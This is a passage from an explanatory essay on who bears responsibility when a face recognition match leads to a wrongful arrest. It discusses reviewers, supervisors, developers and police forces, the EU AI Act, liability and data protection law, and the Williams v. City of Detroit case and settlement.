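| Reviewer | Accepted the match | Little or none | What they compared and why they accepted | Nothing |

The supervisor's share of the blame depends on what she could have changed. If the force gave her two reviewers for 240 searches an hour, she could allow them only 30 seconds per search. Most of her blame then passes to whoever decided on the staffing, unless she knew how the time limit affected accuracy and told nobody.

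Blaming one of the four does not reduce the blame on the others. If the developer was dishonest, a careless reviewer is still at fault for being careless. Compensation does have to be divided among them, because the electrician's loss was a fixed €2,000.

### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the screen had also warned that the still was too dark for a reliable comparison, and the reviewer could have sent the case to a colleague without any penalty. The reviewer would then be blameworthy for ignoring the warning, because they had a reason to doubt the match and a way to act on that doubt. But if the colleague would also have had only 30 seconds, the match would probably have gone through anyway, which reduces the reviewer's share of the blame for the arrest. And if the warning appears on nine cases in ten, reviewers can't refer every flagged case and still do their job, so the fault lies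 largely with whoever designed the warning or kept it in use.

If there had been no warning, but the reviewer had refused a course in comparing faces, Baum and colleagues would call this a case for indirect responsibility, because someone who is to blame for their own ignorance can be to blame for what it leads to. But the force would have to show that the course works. If colleagues who took it also accept the match 34 times out of 40, the refusal was wrong but did not lead to the arrest. If the reviewer had asked for the course and the supervisor had refused, the same reasoning would apply to the supervisor.

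Finally, suppose the developer knew from its own tests that the maps look the same on wrong matches as on correct ones, but told the force that they help reviewers catch errors. The developer is then mostly to blame for the force's trust in the map, and the force has a good claim to recover what it paid the electrician. The force is still to blame for allowing arrests without other evidence, which would have been reckless even with a much better map. The reviewer's position barely changes, though they now have a grievance of their own.

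### Blame for the nearest person

In real accidents, people often blame whoever was closest to the controls, even when that person had only limited control over the technology. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that blaming the operator protects the technology.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps sending cooling water to the reactor because they thought too much was flowing. The control room had no direct gauge for the water in the steam generator tank, so the operators relied on an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. A filter had been clogging for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down to deal with it. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline blamed it primarily on human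 error.

Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators could not see the fault, and the press blamed the computer. Investigators had spent months tracing the error to the manufacturer before the story became public. This suggests that a police force should not rush to name a culprit in the first days after a wrongful arrest, when the reviewer's approval of the match is all anyone knows about.

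Elish writes about how people perceive blame, not about legal liability, and she does not claim that operators are always innocent. A person can be partly to blame and still absorb blame that belongs to others. For example, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had misclassified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. There were also concerns that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

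After analysing 41 policy documents, Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies assign to them. Requiring a human reviewer therefore makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, and lets the agency and the vendor blame the reviewer when it fails. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that a system is suitable, and that people can oversee it, before they adopt it. He would then have the public review that evidence.

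In the electrician's case, Green would ask why the force bought the system before running the test with 40 colleagues. Sterz and colleagues accept much of this criticism but warn against giving up on oversight, because operators have caught automated errors in some settings. The face-matching evidence supports both sides. The untrained reviewers in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues caught most false matches, so review has some value. But they had no time limit and didn't see the system's answer, so their results can't justify a 30-second review with the answer on the screen.

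### Explanations that make a person responsible

Baum and colleagues are more hopeful about keeping a human decision-maker. They want someone to be responsible for each decision because people who can be blamed have an incentive to take care, and because people who suffer an injustice should have someone who can admit it, apologise and make amends. Developers often can't fill that role, because they may have been unable to foresee a particular error or may have built the best system possible. When many people are involved, it can also be unclear whether any one of them is at fault.

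Simply adding a person doesn't solve this. Their example is Herbert, a personnel manager whose software recommends rejecting April, a Black applicant. The argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing, under the description that matters.
2. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April. If the software is secretly biased, he can't know that he is discriminating against her, so he is not responsible for that.
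3. If he thinks April is a strong candidate and the software disagrees, he can't tell whether it has noticed something he missed or made a mistake. Without its reasons, either choice is arbitrary.
4. An explanation that gives the software's reasons lets him weigh them against his own. If the reason was her race, or a postcode that stands in for race, he can see that following the advice may be discrimination.
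5. He is then in a position to know what he is doing, and can properly take the blame if he goes ahead.

The explanation has to be faithful, not a plausible story made up afterwards. Baum and colleagues also allow exceptions where a person has too little time to take in an explanation, as in an emergency in a self-driving car. A fully automatic system may then be better, even though nobody is directly responsible for its decisions.

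#### The objection from lookalikes

Herbert's explanation helps him because the fault is in the system's reason. In the electrician's case, the system matched the faces because the noses and mouths look alike. They do look alike, as a lookalike's would, so the explanation doesn't help the reviewer tell the electrician from the thief.

The explanation can still expose the reviewer to blame afterwards. An investigator who knows how the case ended can print the map showing that the match depended on the nose and mouth, and ask why anyone trusted it. The reviewer had the system's reasons and so seems answerable for accepting them. Yet 34 of 40 colleagues accept the match with the explanation, and 34 of 40 accept it without. The explanation has made the reviewer easier to blame without helping them catch the error. Gaube and colleagues describe the general danger as an illusion of control, in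 which people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the agency.

Baum and colleagues have a good reply, which follows from the first step of their argument. The reviewer was in a position to know that they were accepting a match, but not that the match was wrong. An explanation that doesn't help the reviewer recognize a wrong match can't make them responsible for the error. Baum and colleagues also deny that having a human decision-maker frees companies of responsibility. Developers and deployers can still be indirectly responsible, and a reviewer who sees the system's reasons may be the first to notice that the developer sold a faulty product.

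The reply protects the reviewer only if the people assigning blame ask what the explanation enabled the reviewer to know, and many will ask only whether there was one. A deployer should therefore hold reviewers responsible for missing an error despite an explanation only after a test has shown that the explanation helps them catch errors. It is fair to expect the deployer to run this test, because it chose the explanation and has the cases to test it on. If reviewers have 30 seconds per decision, the exception for time pressure might apply even when the explanation is informative.

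### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include remote biometric identification, such as a search of camera stills against mugshots. Verification systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be are excluded, so a police search has to meet requirements that may not apply to an ordinary passport gate. The Act calls the developer the "provider".

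| Provision | Main duty |
|---|---|
| Article 13 | The developer must make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and must supply instructions that cover its accuracy and known limits |
| Article 14 | The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, including by overriding or stopping it |
| Article 14(5) | At least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority must separately confirm a remote identification before the deployer acts on it |
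| Article 26 | The deployer must follow the instructions, give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need, monitor the system and keep its logs |
| Article 86 | The deployer must give a person affected by certain decisions a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

None of these duties falls on the reviewer personally. In the electrician's case, the 30-second limit would raise the question of whether the force gave its reviewers the support Article 26 requires. The developer would have to show that its design allowed effective oversight, as Article 14 requires.

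Article 13 does not require a saliency map or written reasons. *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* notes that the instructions must cover information relevant to explaining the output only "where applicable". Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do, such as interpret the output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. Sterz and colleagues criticise the list as uneven because it names a stop button but does not define "effective" oversight or mention understanding the system's input. For a face match, that input includes the dark still that led to the wrong match. Courts will have to decide what counts as effective oversight.

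#### The two-person check

The check in Article 14(5) does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are the settings in which a wrong match is most likely to deprive someone of their liberty.

The two people must confirm the match "separately", but the article does not forbid the second from knowing the first's answer. Under the Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, one of the two can be the person operating the system.

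Even independent checks need enough time. If each reviewer has an 85% chance of accepting the electrician's match in 30 seconds, the chance that two independent reviewers both accept it is 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%. If three minutes each lowers the individual chance to 30%, the chance that both accept it falls to 0.30 × 0.30, or 9%. A force that allows only 30 seconds could comply with the two-person rule and still let most such errors through.

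#### Police decisions and the right to an explanation

Article 26 also bars police from making a decision that adversely affects someone's legal position based solely on the output of a retrospective face search. A force could argue that it also relied on the reviewer. The success of that argument should depend on whether the reviewer actually assessed the match.

The electrician might not learn much under Article 86. It entitles people to learn what part the system played and the main elements of the decision, but not necessarily why two faces received a high score. EU or national law can also restrict the right, for example to protect an investigation.

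#### When the duties apply

As adopted in 2024, the Act applied all five provisions from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed an amending package, the Digital Omnibus, that would postpone the high-risk duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as biometric identification. The proposal did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86. Anyone judging a match made after August 2026 therefore needs to check each article's date in the amended Act. The 2024 text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

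### Compensation and data protection in the EU

A deployer or developer that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, although each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined. The electrician would get none of this money, because the Act does not create a right to compensation.

The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software as a product and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. To claim compensation, an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can presume a defect if the developer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, and can ease the burden of proof if the system is too complex for the claimant to prove the case.

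Under the directive, a developer's liability to the victim does not shrink when a defect and another person's mistake together cause the damage. The developer therefore can't reduce what it owes by arguing that the reviewer should have caught the error, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the deployer under national law.

The directive would still be a poor fit for the electrician's case. It provides compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or private data, but not for a night in a cell or a lost job unless they come with such harm. He would probably have to sue the police under national law.

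He may also have a claim under data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with exceptions, not to face decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that are based solely on automated processing. Police investigations come under a separate law, Directive (EU) 2016/680, whose Article 11 prohibits such decisions unless the law authorises them and provides safeguards, including human intervention. Both laws provide for compensation when unlawful processing causes damage.

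Much depends on the meaning of "solely" in the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. European data protection authorities have advised that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a match that reviewers accept almost every time might count as an automated decision, but the Court has not ruled on this for face matches. If it ruled that such matches do count, a token review would protect the deployer much less than Green fears.

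### Williams v. City of Detroit

On 2 October 2018, someone stole watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, police took a blurry still from the store's video and had the Michigan State Police run a face recognition search. The search returned an expired driving licence photograph of Robert Williams, who was nowhere near the store at the time. His was the first publicly reported case of a false face match leading to a wrongful arrest.

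ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which sets out Williams's side of the case, describes the investigation. The store's camera had filmed, in poor light, a man who wore a hat and never looked at the lens. The search returned Williams's old licence photograph but not his current one. Detective Donald Bussa then arranged a photo line-up for a security consultant who had not been in the store that day. She had watched the same video, knew that face recognition had produced the lead, and compared the line-up with a still from the video. Bussa stood a few feet away while she picked Williams.

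She was in effect a second reviewer of the same images who already knew the first answer, so her choice added very little evidence, even though it looked independent.

Bussa asked for an arrest warrant. The complaint alleges that he mentioned the face match but left out that the image was poor, the photograph was expired and the "witness" had seen no crime. He also had not checked where Williams was during the theft. Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit. Police arrested him on 9 January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.

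Detroit's police chief at the time, James Craig, called the investigation "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work". That is partly fair, because Bussa had more than 30 seconds and could have checked an alibi. But the complaint also alleges that he had received no training as a detective and that the department had no policy on face recognition. Detroit police told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024) that staff were following general policies at the time, and that the department wrote a specific one after the arrest. Bussa deserved some of the blame, but blaming only him would also hold him responsible for the gaps in training and policy.

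Williams sued the city, the chief and Bussa in April 2021, but not the software's developer or the Michigan State Police. The case ended on 28 June 2024 with a settlement in which the city admitted no liability. Detroit paid him $300,000 (ABC News, *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*). The settlement also produced new rules, but no finding about who was legally at fault.

#### The new rules

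The settlement is attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024). Its rules answer the complaint's allegations closely:

| What Williams alleged | What the rules now require |
|---|---|
| Police searched for a shoplifter using a dark, partly hidden face | Searches only for serious violent crimes and first-degree home invasion; examiners must reject unsuitable images |
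| The match was to an expired licence photograph, and the current one did not match | A report stating when the matched photograph was taken, and the number and dates of the person's other photographs in the database |
| A consultant who had not seen the theft picked him from a line-up | No photo line-ups with people who were not eyewitnesses, and none based on a face match without an independent and reliable reason |
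| The consultant knew about the face match, and the detective was in the room | Blind line-ups, and no mention of face recognition to the witness |
| The warrant request left out the weaknesses of the match | The report goes with any warrant request and, if charges follow, to the prosecutor |
| Nobody checked where he was | Independent, reliable evidence beyond a face match and a line-up before any arrest |

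A second examiner and a supervisor must also approve every lead. The directive tells the first examiner to "corroborate" the lead with the second, which is not a blind second review. Breaking the rules is major misconduct, and the stated penalty is dismissal. Examiners could therefore become new crumple zones, blamed for errors they had little control over, but the directive does give them real power, including the power to refuse a search.

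Every report has to warn that a match is not a positive identification, and that the result will always be false if the suspect's photograph is not in the database. But in a letter on police policy, the ACLU of Maryland wrote that police in most of the known wrongful arrests had received such a warning and made the arrest anyway. The requirement for independent evidence is much stronger than a warning because it limits what officers may do.

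The settlement also gave the department 180 days to audit every arrest and warrant that followed a face recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023, and required it to notify the prosecutor of any that lacked independent evidence. For four years, the city can't weaken the new protections, and the court can enforce the agreement until June 2028. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls the policies the best in the nation for police departments that insist on using the technology, which the ACLU opposes in any form.

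### Suing an individual officer in the United States

Williams sued under 42 U.S.C. § 1983, the federal law that lets people sue state and local officials for violating their constitutional rights. Showing that police arrested the wrong person is not enough to win such a case. The Fourth Amendment requires probable cause, and the Supreme Court held in *Baker v. McCollan* (1979) that the Constitution does not guarantee that police will arrest only the guilty.

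A warrant makes the claim harder to win, because a judge has already approved the arrest. Under *Malley v. Briggs* (1986), an officer who applied for the warrant is liable if no reasonably competent officer would have thought there was probable cause. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), the person arrested can instead show that the officer misled the judge deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that the warrant would have lacked probable cause without the deception. An honest mistake or ordinary carelessness isn't enough. This is why so much of Williams's complaint was about what Bussa had left out.

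Officers can also claim qualified immunity, which protects them unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time. That usually means earlier court decisions had made clear that such conduct was illegal. An officer can argue that no such decision dealt with face recognition. The person suing would answer that the rule against misleading a judge is old and applies regardless of the technology.

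Cities don't have qualified immunity, but under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978) they aren't liable just because they employ the officer. Their own policy or custom must have caused the violation. A lack of training counts only if it shows deliberate indifference to people's rights, which is harder to prove than negligence. Williams's allegations that Detroit had no policy and no training were therefore central to his claim against the city.

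These rules can leave a wrongfully arrested person with nothing under § 1983, even when several people caused the arrest and some deserve blame for it. This may happen if the officer was careless but not reckless and the city's training was poor but not deliberately so. When claims do succeed, the officer rarely pays. Schwartz (2014) found in *Police Indemnification* that governments paid about 99.98% of the money plaintiffs recovered in civil rights cases against the police forces she studied.

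An examiner who only forwarded a candidate is even harder to sue than the detective, because someone else decided to seek the arrest. In the electrician's case, a US court might well find that neither the reviewer nor the supervisor violated his rights, and focus instead on the police force's rule that an accepted match was enough for an arrest.

### Records for assigning responsibility

The review log described earlier covers one match. An investigator can use it to see that the reviewer accepted the match after 30 seconds, but not who decided how long the review would take or whether anyone could have done better. To find that out, the investigator needs records from other parts of the organisation and from the developer.

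| Question | Record that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Could a reviewer have caught the error? | Blind retests of the same pair under the same conditions |
| Did the explanation help? | Trials of reviewers with and without it, and the exact map or text on the screen |
| Was the warning worth heeding? | How often it appeared on correct and wrong matches |
| Who set the time limit? | Staffing plans, targets, and any objections from staff |
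| Who lacked training, and why? | Courses offered, requested, refused and completed |
| Who knew about a fault? | The developer's test results and fault notices, with dates and recipients |
| Why did the match lead to an arrest? | The arrest policy, the warrant request and the evidence that officers left out |

The explanation has to be saved during the review because it may come out differently later. Methods that use random masks, such as CorrRISE, can produce a slightly different map on each run, and a software update can change the map completely.

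Article 12 of the AI Act requires logs of remote biometric identification to record at least when each use began and ended, the database searched, the image that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The logs don't have to include the time limit or the explanation. Under Article 26, deployers must keep logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Williams sued 15 months after his arrest, and the search was even earlier, so a deployer that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have had them when he sued.

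Records also have to reach the person affected. In June 2022, 14 months after Williams sued Detroit, the court granted his request to compel the city to hand over evidence (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Williams v. City of Detroit*). A year later his lawyers asked for sanctions against the city, in part because it had failed to produce a prepared witness. Williams's policing expert worked from material that included the store's photographs, the image used in the search, the lead report, the line-up and the prosecutor's notes (Tarrant, 2024, *Expert Report of Perry Tarrant*). He could not have compared what the detective knew with what the prosecutor was told if he had seen only the lead report.
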